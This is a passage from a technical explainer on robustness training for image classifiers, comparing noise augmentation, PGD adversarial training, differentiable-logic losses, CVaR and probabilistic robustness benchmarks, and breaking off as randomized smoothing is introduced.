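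Suppose one of the points is the violation from the earlier example, with margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a loss of 24. Raising the closest score lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while raising the most distant one lowers it at a rate of 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient is therefore largest with respect to the score closest to c. At a point where one of the scores is above c, the loss is 0 and stays at 0 under any small change of the weights, so the point has zero gradient and does not affect the update.

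### Why the signal fades

If the violation rate is v, a training step with 128 random points includes at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − v)¹²⁸. This probability is 72% when v is 1%, 12% when v is 0.1%, and 0.0128% (about one step in 7,800) when v is one in a million. At this last rate, a run of 100 passes over 60,000 training examples, with one random point per example, takes about 46,900 steps and would include about six violations. When a step includes one violation, its gradient is averaged with 127 zeros. In steps without violations, only the data loss changes the weights, and it can undo the correction.

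Larger batches would make the estimate of J more accurate, but rare violations barely affect J. If the loss is 24 throughout a violating part that fills one millionth of the region, this part adds only 0.000024 to J. With equal weights on the two losses, lowering the data loss by more than this reduces the total loss more than removing every one of these violations would. Under the maximum-loss objective, the same violations add 24.

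Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not go flat in this way. It equals −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct class, and its slope with respect to that class's score is −(1 − q). At q = 0.99 the slope is still −0.01. Noise augmentation with cross-entropy therefore updates the network using every noisy copy, including the correctly classified ones, and can widen the margin around typical noisy copies before any is misclassified.

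A logical loss can also keep a nonzero gradient after the property is satisfied. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules of several differentiable logics. In DL2, the loss for the comparison t ≤ t′ is zero once the comparison is true. STL, a logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted from Signal Temporal Logic, uses the plain difference t′ − t, which keeps improving as the margin widens. However, averaging this difference over random points can hide a large violation. If the violation score t − t′ is −1 at 999,999 points and 100 at one point, the average is still about −0.9999, and training can lower it further by widening margins where the property already holds.

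### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Chris Bishop worked out the effect of small noise in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Suppose the network has a single output f(x), the loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)², and the noise η is independent in each coordinate with mean 0 and variance σ². For small noise,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + η · ∇f(x) + ½ ηᵀHη

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ηᵢ vanish because the noise has mean 0, and ηᵢηⱼ averages to σ² if i = j and to 0 otherwise. Up to terms in σ², this leaves

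average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖₂² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H

Here tr H is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each coordinate. The last term averages to zero over the data if f(x) is the mean of y for each x, which is the function that minimises the squared error. The loss is then the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the input.

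For a linear model f(x) = w · x the second derivatives are zero and the result is exact. Noise adds the penalty σ²‖w‖₂², the sum of the squared weights times σ². An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε instead shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the error, so the worst loss is

(|f(x) − y| + ε‖w‖₁)²

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

The two penalties can lead to different models. If 784 pixels all carry the same signal, any positive weights that add up to 1 predict equally well. With all the weight on one pixel, ‖w‖₂² is 1, and with equal weights it is 1/784. Noise training therefore pushes the model strongly towards equal weights, which average out independent noise. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 in both cases, so an ℓ∞ attack does the same damage to both models. Noise would need a standard deviation of 2.8, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, to disturb the equal-weight model as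 much as an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1.

An ℓ2 attack changes the output by at most ε‖w‖₂, and here equal weights reduce this maximum 28-fold. In the linear case, noise training therefore penalises the same norm that bounds the effect of an ℓ2 attack. For a neural network, the derivation holds only when the noise is small enough that f is close to quadratic over the range of the noise. Randomized smoothing also trains with noise, but to make the model accurate on the noisy copies themselves.

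### Sampled versions of "for every"

Some systems build the sample into the logic. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, group Logic Tensor Networks with DL2 among the systems that push a network to satisfy a logical specification. Logic Tensor Networks gives every formula a truth value between 0 and 1 and interprets "for every x" as a generalised mean over a finite set of points. If the formula has truth values a₁ to aₙ at these points, the usual version is

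truth of "for every x" = 1 − ( (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − aⱼ)^p )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the points where the formula is least true, and as p grows, the result approaches the minimum. Suppose 999 points satisfy a formula completely and one violates it completely. The truth value is 0.999 for p = 1, 0.968 for p = 2, 0.50 for p = 10, and 0 in the limit.

Raising p moves the objective from the average towards the worst sampled point without any search, but the region may contain worse points that were not sampled. At a violation rate of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 random points misses every violation 99.9% of the time. When that happens, and the sampled points all satisfy the formula completely, the truth value is 1 for every p.

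In high dimensions, the largest sampled loss can also be far below the maximum. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 784 equal weights, violations begin when the sum of the inputs rises by 392ε, and the largest possible rise is 784ε. The largest rise is typically about 52ε among 1,000 random points and about 79ε among a million, so even the worst of a million random points would cause no violation to train on.

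Capucci and colleagues address a different gap, between a low loss and a satisfied formula. DL2's guarantee applies to a loss of exactly 0, and they consider it of little use because the loss never reaches 0 in practice. They prove that e^(−loss) equals a formula's degree of satisfaction in a new logic, Quantitative Linear Logic. The theorem covers only formulas without "for every", so a training program still has to choose the points at which to evaluate the loss.

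### Random augmentation compared with adversarial training

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared the two ways of choosing points directly. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and grey pictures of German traffic signs, with ten classes in each. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the input region was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around each picture. They trained networks in several ways:

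- on the original pictures alone;
- with two extra pictures per original, drawn uniformly from the ball;
- with two extra pictures per original made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step of full length;
- with adversarial training, using PGD;
- with a DL2 loss for one of several robustness properties, evaluated at points found by PGD.

Random augmentation did not reduce ordinary accuracy. On clothing, accuracy was 88.6% with random augmentation, 88.2% with the original pictures alone and 85.1% with adversarial training. On traffic signs, the figures were 92.8%, 92.4% and 83.5%, in the same order. Adversarial training improved robustness to attack the most, but the networks trained with random augmentation were less robust than those trained on the original pictures alone.

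Random choice cannot be the whole explanation, because images generated by FGSM also reduced robustness. The effect also depended on network size. Random augmentation made small networks less robust, but when Casadio and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation improved robustness over ordinary training. It still did worse than every method that trained with a constraint loss, so random augmentation was less effective than worst-case search at both sizes.

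Casadio and colleagues distinguish three scores, which later studies also use. "Constraint accuracy" is the share of random points that satisfy the property, "constraint security" is the share of inputs around which an attack finds no violation, and "constraint satisfaction" is the share for which a verifier proves the property. Constraint accuracy was 100% on one robustness property and over 98% on another. They called these values deceptively high and left them out of their detailed comparison.

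The verified scores come from smaller networks with 30 hidden units. For each of 200 test pictures, the verifier Marabou checked whether any perturbation in the ball could move the output by more than 10.

| Training | Clothing: property proved | Traffic signs: property proved |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DL2 loss for this property | 65.8% | 24.0% |
| DL2 loss for a stricter property | 100.0% | 97.0% |

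The stricter property limits the change in the output to 10 times the size of the perturbation. This allows a change of only 1 at the edge of the ball, which leaves a wide margin. No network provably satisfied the stricter property itself for any picture. Both DL2 networks were trained on points from PGD, and the verified comparison includes no network trained with random augmentation.

### The same networks on random and attacked points

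Flinkow and colleagues built a framework for hyper-rectangles that allows random and attacked points to be compared for the same network. In one experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and required that no perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 change any output by more than 0.05. They then drew one random point around each test image and also ran PGD around that image.

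| Training | Correct digits | Random points that satisfy the property | Attacked points that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 loss with PGD | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy-logic loss with PGD | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

For the ordinary network, about 14% of random points are violations, yet PGD finds a violation near more than 99% of the images. Training with PGD improves both scores but lowers accuracy somewhat. The figures come from the best of the last ten passes over the data, chosen using the test scores. This makes them slightly optimistic, but it can't explain a rise from 0.49% to 92%.

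The network in their second experiment has only six input coordinates. It keeps a gliding drone, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, on a straight descending path by shifting the drone's centre of mass. The properties specify what the controller must do in particular situations, for example that it must pitch the drone down whenever the drone is far above the path.

| Property | Ordinary training: random points | Ordinary training: attacked points | DL2 with PGD: random points | DL2 with PGD: attacked points |
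|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pitch down when far above the path | 96.88% | 34.38% | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2. Moderate output when close to the path at a suitable angle | 23.44% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% |
| 3. Pitch up when close above the path and descending fast | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% |
| 4. Limited change in output near the path | 57.81% | 0% | 100% | 71.88% |

The first property shows that random points can mislead even in six dimensions. For the second and third properties, however, they reveal the problem at once, and the 128 random points in a training step would include dozens of violations. The training signal would fade only later, as violations became rare. A score of 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test probably used few points. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 test points, and 64 draws without a violation show only that the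 average violation rate is at most 4.6%, with 95% confidence. For the fourth property, PGD still found violations in 28% of cases after training.

These gains came with a loss of precision. The typical error was 3% of the output range after ordinary training and between 6% and 15% after DL2 training, depending on the property.

This study shows how much random points miss when they are used to check a network. It includes no network trained on random points, so it does not show how robust such training would make a network.

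### When the search has no slope to follow

A flat loss can also stall PGD. If the search starts at a point where the property holds and the loss is 0 all around it, the gradient is 0 and the search does not move. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice.

They trained small convolutional networks with several differentiable logics and measured each network in four ways: on random points, with PGD guided by the same logic as in training, with PGD guided by Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), and with Marabou. Comparisons in QLL keep their slope when they are true. If a and b are the losses of two statements, the loss of "a and b" is

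(1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

This is a smooth version of the larger loss, so both parts always affect the gradient. The table gives averages over five training runs, with p = 5 for QLL.

| Property and training | Random points | PGD with the training logic | PGD with QLL | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digit keeps its class, radius 0.2** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 94.0% | n/a | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel logic | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
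| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| QLL | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% |
| **Clothing does not become footwear, or the reverse, radius 0.1** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | n/a | 35.8% | 19.0% |
| DL2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% |
| QLL | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% |

For the network trained with Gödel logic, PGD with the same logic gave almost the same score as random points (94.7% against 95.3%), but PGD with the QLL loss found a violation around nearly every image. The Gödel search had apparently become little better than random sampling, both in this evaluation and when choosing points during training. The Gödel network is therefore an accidental and imperfect test of training on random points with a flat loss. It ended up barely more robust than the ordinary network.

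The networks score almost the same under random sampling. On the clothing property, their random-sampling scores lie between 99.8% and 99.9%, while the proved share ranges from 19% to 87%, except for QLL with p = 1, where it reaches 97.4%.

A simpler property, that the correct class's score stays above a fixed threshold, isolates the effect of the flat part of the loss. Its formula has no "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in whether they cut the comparison off at zero. Marabou proved this property for 24.2% of digits after DL2 training and for 93.4% after training with either STL or QLL. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 15.2% and 99.0%. The property does not guarantee correct classification, because another class's score can still rise above the correct one.

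The results vary widely between runs, and the 46.0% for QLL has a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points. Marabou reached no decision within its 30-second limit for another 30% of those images. A better loss is not always enough. On 340 photographs of dice, where the networks had to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, no method brought the proved share above 15%. The networks are also small, so that Marabou can analyse them.

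### Noise combined with a gradient step

Noise can still help a gradient-based search during training. PGD with ten steps needs ten gradient computations per batch to find the training points, so many developers would prefer FGSM, which needs one. When the loss is linear in the input, as in the example above, FGSM finds the exact worst point of an ℓ∞ ball. But training a neural network with FGSM can suddenly fail. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network stays robust to single-step attacks, but its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. The loss develops a sharp peak along the FGSM direction, so a full-length step no longer reaches a damaging point.

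de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevent this in most settings with a method they call N-FGSM:

1. Add uniform noise between −k and k to every pixel, with k = 2ε by default.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Train on the result, without projecting it back into the ball of radius ε.

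An earlier variant, RS-FGSM, starts from noise within the ball, takes a gradient step, and clips the result back into the ball. Clipping can remove much of the gradient step, which makes the training point more like plain noise. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the radius measured on a scale of 0 to 255 per pixel. Accuracy under attack is measured against PGD with 50 steps and 10 starting points.

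| Training | Clean accuracy, radius 8 | Accuracy under attack, radius 8 | Accuracy under attack, radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RS-FGSM | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 27.7% |
| PGD, ten steps | 80.7% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

de Jorge and colleagues also trained networks on the noise alone. This improved accuracy under attack at small radii but gave no significant protection at larger ones. In N-FGSM, the noise accounts for an average of 4/7 of the squared length of the perturbation, yet it cannot replace the gradient step. The step cannot replace the noise either: without it, accuracy under attack was zero even when they made the step longer.

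The amount of noise has to match the step size. At radius 8, a step 1.25 times the usual length gave 0% with k = 0.5ε and 49.7% with k = ε. The shape of the noise distribution made little difference. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave 48.3%, compared with 48.1% in the default setting. The researchers suggest that strong noise keeps the loss close to linear around each image, so a single step still gives a good estimate of the worst point. They connect this to Bishop's penalty on sensitivity.

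The default setting does not work in every case. A wider network needed k = 4ε at radius 16 on CIFAR-10, and it needed a shorter gradient step at the largest radii on photographs of house numbers. The N-FGSM network's accuracy at radius 8 also falls from 48.1% to 44.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and a still stronger attack could lower it further.

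## Training experiments: aiming between the average and the worst case

Noise augmentation minimises the average loss over a region, and adversarial training minimises the largest loss. Intermediate objectives allow some violations but still penalise a tail of high losses.

### The case for tolerating rare violations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training to guarding against rare events. A worst-case objective treats violations that fill a billionth of the region the same as violations that fill half of it, so a network may lose accuracy to remove errors that random noise would almost never produce. They propose counting an input as a failure only if the violation rate around it is above a tolerance ρ.

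*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) criticizes both ways of measuring robustness. The worst case can exaggerate the risk from areas of almost no volume, while the average can overlook small areas that still matter. The worst case isn't useful for Gaussian noise, because the noise can in principle reach any point.

Robey and colleagues calculate the benefit of relaxing the worst-case criterion for two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud, with an ℓ2 ball of radius ε as the input region. Suppose the classes are equally common, the clouds have standard deviation 1 in all 784 coordinates, their centres lie 3 units from the boundary, and ε = 2. The boundary misclassifies 0.13% of points. Under the worst-case criterion, a point also fails if it is within 2 units of the boundary, which raises the failure rate to 15.9%. With a tolerance of 1%, a correctly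 classified point fails only if it is within 0.17 units of the boundary, and the failure rate is 0.23%. The distance is this small because a flat boundary 0.17 units from the ball's centre cuts off only 1% of its volume.

In this example, the same flat boundary is best under all three criteria, so the improvement comes entirely from the criterion, which excludes the small part of the ball where an attacker would look. Robey and colleagues also construct learning problems in which a fixed number of training examples is enough for any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, while the worst-case version requires a number that grows as log₂(1/ρ₀).

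### A power mean of the losses

Rice and colleagues put the average and the maximum on one scale with the generalised mean that Logic Tensor Networks applies to truth values. For a loss L and an input distribution p, it is

( mean over x drawn from p of L(x)^q )^(1/q)

As q rises from 1, this moves from the average loss towards the maximum. Suppose ten random points around an image have the losses

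0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 2.4, 5.0

Their average is 1.00. The power mean is 1.79 for q = 2, 3.97 for q = 10 and 4.89 for q = 100.

For large q, a few points with high losses dominate the result, and a plain random sample will usually miss them. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling. Let z(t) be the mean of L^t, and let p_t be the distribution whose density is proportional to L(x)^t p(x), which favours high losses more strongly as t rises. Differentiating gives

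d ln z(t) / dt = mean over x drawn from p_t of ln L(x)

Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the power mean. The estimator raises t from 0 to q in small steps, draws one point from p_t at each step, and takes the geometric mean of the losses. It draws the points with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to explore faster than a random walk. Each draw takes several gradient computations, so the method suits measurement better than training. Robey and colleagues add that q is hard to interpret, because no value of q corresponds to tolerating, say, 1% of violations.

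### The mean of the worst losses

The most direct way to tolerate high losses on a share ρ of the region is to minimise a quantile, the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most that share. In the list of ten losses, with ρ = 0.2, the quantile is 0.8. Quantiles are awkward to optimise, so Robey and colleagues replace them with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that equals the mean of the worst share ρ of the losses. CVaR is never below the quantile, and in this example it is 3.7, the mean of 2.4 and 5.0.

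CVaR is also the solution of a simple minimisation over one number α:

CVaR = min over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × mean of max(L − α, 0) ]

| α | Losses above α | Value of the bracket at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.85 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.70 |
| 2.4 | 1 | 3.70 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 4.00 |

Raising α slightly changes the bracket at a rate of 1 minus (share of losses above α)/ρ. The bracket therefore falls as long as more than 20% of the losses lie above α, and rises once fewer do. A training step uses this as follows:

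1. Draw M random points around each image in the batch and compute their losses.
2. Move that image's α up if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and down if fewer do. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a few times.
3. Discard the points with losses below α, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the excess of the others over α.

With cross-entropy loss, a low enough CVaR also bounds the violation rate. When a network picks a wrong class, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the violation rate were ρ or more, the worst fraction ρ of losses would all be at least ln 2. A CVaR below ln 2 therefore implies a violation rate below ρ.

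But CVaR is sensitive to rare extremes. If the largest of the ten losses rose from 5 to 50, the quantile would stay at 0.8 while CVaR would rise from 3.7 to 26.2. Like other methods that train on random points, this one also misses rare violations. With 20 draws per image and ρ = 0.05, the tail contains one point on average.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, about 0.03. They drew 100 points around each test image and counted the images where at most 1% of the points were violations.

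| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Images with at most 1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Power mean | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training kept nearly all of the ordinary accuracy and had the highest score in the last column, 5.65 percentage points above the best of nine other methods, but it gave no protection against PGD attacks. On handwritten digits, CVaR and PGD training had nearly the same score in the last column (98.54% and 98.34%), although their accuracies under attack were 26.03% and 94.45%.

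### Searching for the widest violating area

AT-PR, a 2025 method that *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a hybrid, keeps the gradient search but changes its target. For each training image, it runs PGD from several starting points to find a handful of candidate violations. It then explores the decision boundary around each candidate to estimate the largest radius k within which every point is also a violation, and trains on the candidate with the largest k. Ordinary PGD training would use the point with the highest loss, even if the region of violations around it is tiny.

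Removing the widest area is meant to lower the violation rate most. In high dimensions, though, areas of the same width can have very different volumes. A slab that spans a tenth of an ℓ∞ ball's width along one coordinate and the full width along the others fills 10% of the ball. A cube a tenth as wide as the ball in all 784 directions has the same k but fills only 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of it.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

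Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from two distributions over images. One, p_near, is a Gaussian around the original image x₀. The other, p_loss, favours images on which the network has a high loss:

p_near(x) ∝ exp(−c₁‖x − x₀‖₂²)

p_loss(x) ∝ exp(c₂L(x))

Their product is high at points that are both close to x₀ and badly classified, so adversarial examples are where the two overlap. The proposal is to train the network so that the distributions move apart. To connect this with the violation rate, they prove that

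probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − ( ln Z − H(p_near) − KL(p_near ‖ p_loss) ) / γ

Here Z is the constant that makes p_loss add up to 1, H is entropy, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are, and γ is the lowest value of c₂L at any violation.

The bound is simpler than it looks. Written out, the numerator equals c₂ times the mean loss under p_near, as their appendix confirms. Since every violation has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, γ is at least c₂ ln 2, and therefore

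probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (mean loss under Gaussian noise) / ln 2

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large if its mean is small. A mean loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 90%, and a guarantee of 99% requires a mean loss of 0.007. Maximising the bound means minimising the mean loss, which is the same as training with Gaussian noise.

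Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir actually run a different method, which draws training points from the product distribution by Langevin dynamics, alternating gradient steps with small random ones. Weighting each point by exp(−c₂L) would cancel the sampler's bias toward high losses and recover plain Gaussian noise. But they draw only one point per image and compare weights across a batch, so these weights would nearly remove the hard images from training. They therefore replace c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with 0.001, so that two points whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1%.

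For large batches, their appendix shows that each image contributes a soft maximum of its losses,

(1/λ) ln( mean over x drawn from p_near of exp(λL(x)) )

with λ = 0.419, though images with high losses count slightly less. On the list of ten losses this formula gives 1.66, between the average of 1.00 and the maximum of 5.0. Robey and colleagues had tried the same kind of objective with ordinary random points, and only 76.46% of images met their 1% tolerance, fewer than after ordinary training. The way a method finds its training points may matter more than the formula it applies to their losses.

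The appendix also assumes that the sampler is exact. Langevin dynamics with a step size of 0.3 would normally add noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77, but the experiments use 0.001. With so little noise, the sampler is close to a gradient search for the worst point, with a penalty on distance instead of a fixed boundary.

### Worst-case training and the violation rate

These methods were hard to compare because each came with its own tests. PRBench is a benchmark of 229 trained models across 7 image data sets, 10 network architectures and 13 training methods. Its main measure is the probability that a correctly classified image is still classified correctly under random noise, estimated from 100 draws per image. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard network. The attack is AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, and the noise is drawn uniformly from an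 ℓ∞ ball.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robustness to noise, radius 0.03 | Robustness to noise, radius 0.12 | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
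| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduce KL-PGD, a variant of PGD training that searches for the point where the network's output differs most from its output on the clean image.

At radius 0.03, the violation rate is 0.88% with uniform-noise training and 0.37% with PGD training, even though PGD does not account for how common violations are. The gap is much wider at radius 0.12, about four times the training radius. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that worst-case training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but that training on noise does not improve worst-case robustness. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at the violation rate.

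The CVaR network's results also show that testing with one weak attack can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was 41.79% under PGD with ten steps and 33.45% with twenty. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also follows a gradient but uses a different loss, reduced it to 0%.

### Which images count

These results seem to contradict those of Robey and colleagues, who found that CVaR outperformed PGD at the same radius. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect an evaluation error. They report that the earlier code includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise, and argue that a network should not get credit for stability when it is "robustly wrong".

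The formula that Robey and colleagues published requires the correct class under noise, so an image that is always misclassified counts as a failure. Their CIFAR-10 scores fit this reading, since none is higher than the network's clean accuracy. The studies use different denominators, with one counting all images and the other only correctly classified images. Dividing the earlier scores by clean accuracy gives about 94.4% for CVaR and 97.6% for PGD, which reverses their order.

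Conversely, multiplying PRBench's figures by clean accuracy gives the probability that a random test image is classified correctly both before and after the noise is added.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
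| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

By this measure, PGD training is worse than ordinary training at radius 0.03, because the ordinary errors it adds outnumber the noise-induced errors it prevents. Gaussian-noise training beats PGD at the first three radii and ties with it at 0.12. PRBench's Gaussian noise is somewhat stronger than its uniform noise at the same nominal radius, which may be why training on it prepares a network better for larger perturbations. For ViT-L, a large pre-trained image model, uniform-noise training beats PGD even at 0.12 (89.1% against 85.6%).

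Both denominators are valid. Someone choosing a network for a noisy camera cares about all errors, whether or not noise caused them. Dividing by the correctly classified images isolates the effect of noise, but a network can then score better by misclassifying the difficult images before any noise is added.

PRBench's generalisation figures appear to use all images. At radius 0.03, PGD-trained networks are 11.4 percentage points more robust to noise on training images than on test images, which would be impossible with a test score of 99.63%. The gap is 4.83 points for networks trained on uniform noise, so they lose less of their robustness on new images.

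### Larger noise and missing baselines

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that a method aimed at the violation rate can beat worst-case training after all. Zhao and Khastgir also worked on PRBench. The new tests again use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.12 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
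| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 92.55% | 87.72% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 93.43% | 89.26% | 80.62% |

The robustness scores are higher than clean accuracy at the smaller noise scales, so they must count only correctly classified images, as in PRBench. That denominator can't explain the new result, and clean accuracy is almost equal. The noise scale explains more of it. The new method's lead over PGD grows from 0.27 points at a scale of 0.1 to 3.59 points at 0.2, but PRBench's CIFAR-10 tests stop at 0.12. At 0.12, the largest scale in both studies, their PGD networks score 94.85% and 92.55%. This 2.30-point difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than the new method's 0.88-point lead there.

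The baselines were also trained on smaller perturbations. PGD training used a radius of 8/255, less than a sixth of the largest test scale, whereas the new method's samples have no fixed limit on distance. PGD training at a larger radius might close the gap, with some loss of accuracy. The comparison also leaves out networks trained on plain random noise, even though the lower bound leads to that kind of training. Among the included baselines, clean logit pairing reaches 78.77% at 0.2, which cuts the new method's lead to 1.85 points.

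Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit part of the gain to the weights, which reduce the influence of extreme points. Without the weights, the network still scores 79.81% at 0.2, so most of the improvement over PGD comes from the choice of training points. The remaining 0.81 points are hard to attribute to the weights because they are nearly equal. Adding the same weights to PGD training lowered its score on this network from 77.03% to 75.97%, but raised it from 58.99% to 62.21% on a wider network with the 100-class data set CIFAR-100. These mixed effects could be ordinary variation between training runs, which the published tables don't report.

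### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Every violation rate in these comparisons presupposes a noise distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that testers rarely know the distribution that a deployed network will face. Their answer, first published in November 2025, is to specify a set of possible distributions and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them produces:

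min over p in the set of P( correct class at x + δ ), with δ drawn from p

Every distribution in the set must stay within the chosen ball. The result lies between worst-case robustness and the lowest robustness under any single distribution in the set. If the set has no other restriction, it includes distributions that put all their probability on one violation, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness. The result therefore depends on the choice of set, as it previously depended on the choice of distribution.

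Wang and colleagues use mixtures of 3 to 12 Gaussians. A small network sets the parameters of the mixture, which generates noise at low resolution. They enlarge this noise to the size of the image and squeeze it into the ball, then adjust the parameters by gradient descent to make the classifier fail as often as possible. Finally, they draw fresh noise from the learned distribution and count errors on test images. The noise may be the same for all images or depend on the label, the image or both.

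For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, robustness was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise, 76.29% under the learned distribution and 0% under AutoAttack. Even noise that did not depend on the image or its label reduced robustness to 73.25%, so random noise can cause frequent failures without being tailored to each image. One likely reason is that enlarged low-resolution noise shifts neighbouring pixels together, so it cancels less than independent pixel noise.

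The estimates are less cautious than the definition because the optimisation doesn't always find the worst distribution. Noise that depended only on the label gave 64.88%, while noise that could depend on both the label and the image gave 76.27%. The distributions that can depend on both include all those that depend only on the label, so their true minimum can't be higher, and the optimisation must have missed it. Like the best point that PGD finds, a learned distribution shows that robustness can fall at least this low, but it doesn't rule out a worse distribution.

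Wang and colleagues compare ways of measuring robustness, not ways of training for it, but PRBench gives some evidence on how well training methods work against types of noise not used in training. Under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, robustness at radius 0.12 was 48.09% after uniform-noise training, 69.42% after Gaussian-noise training and 91.29% after PGD training. Here PGD training still leads when all images are counted, with 76.5% against 64.8% for Gaussian-noise training.

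## Randomized smoothing: how sampling yields a worst-case certificate

If 1% of the noisy copies of an image are errors and the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error lies 2.33σ from the image. For a trained network this is only an estimate, because nobody can show that its boundary is flat. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier from the network, for which a flat boundary is the worst case.

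### A vote among noisy copies

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often after one adds Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest

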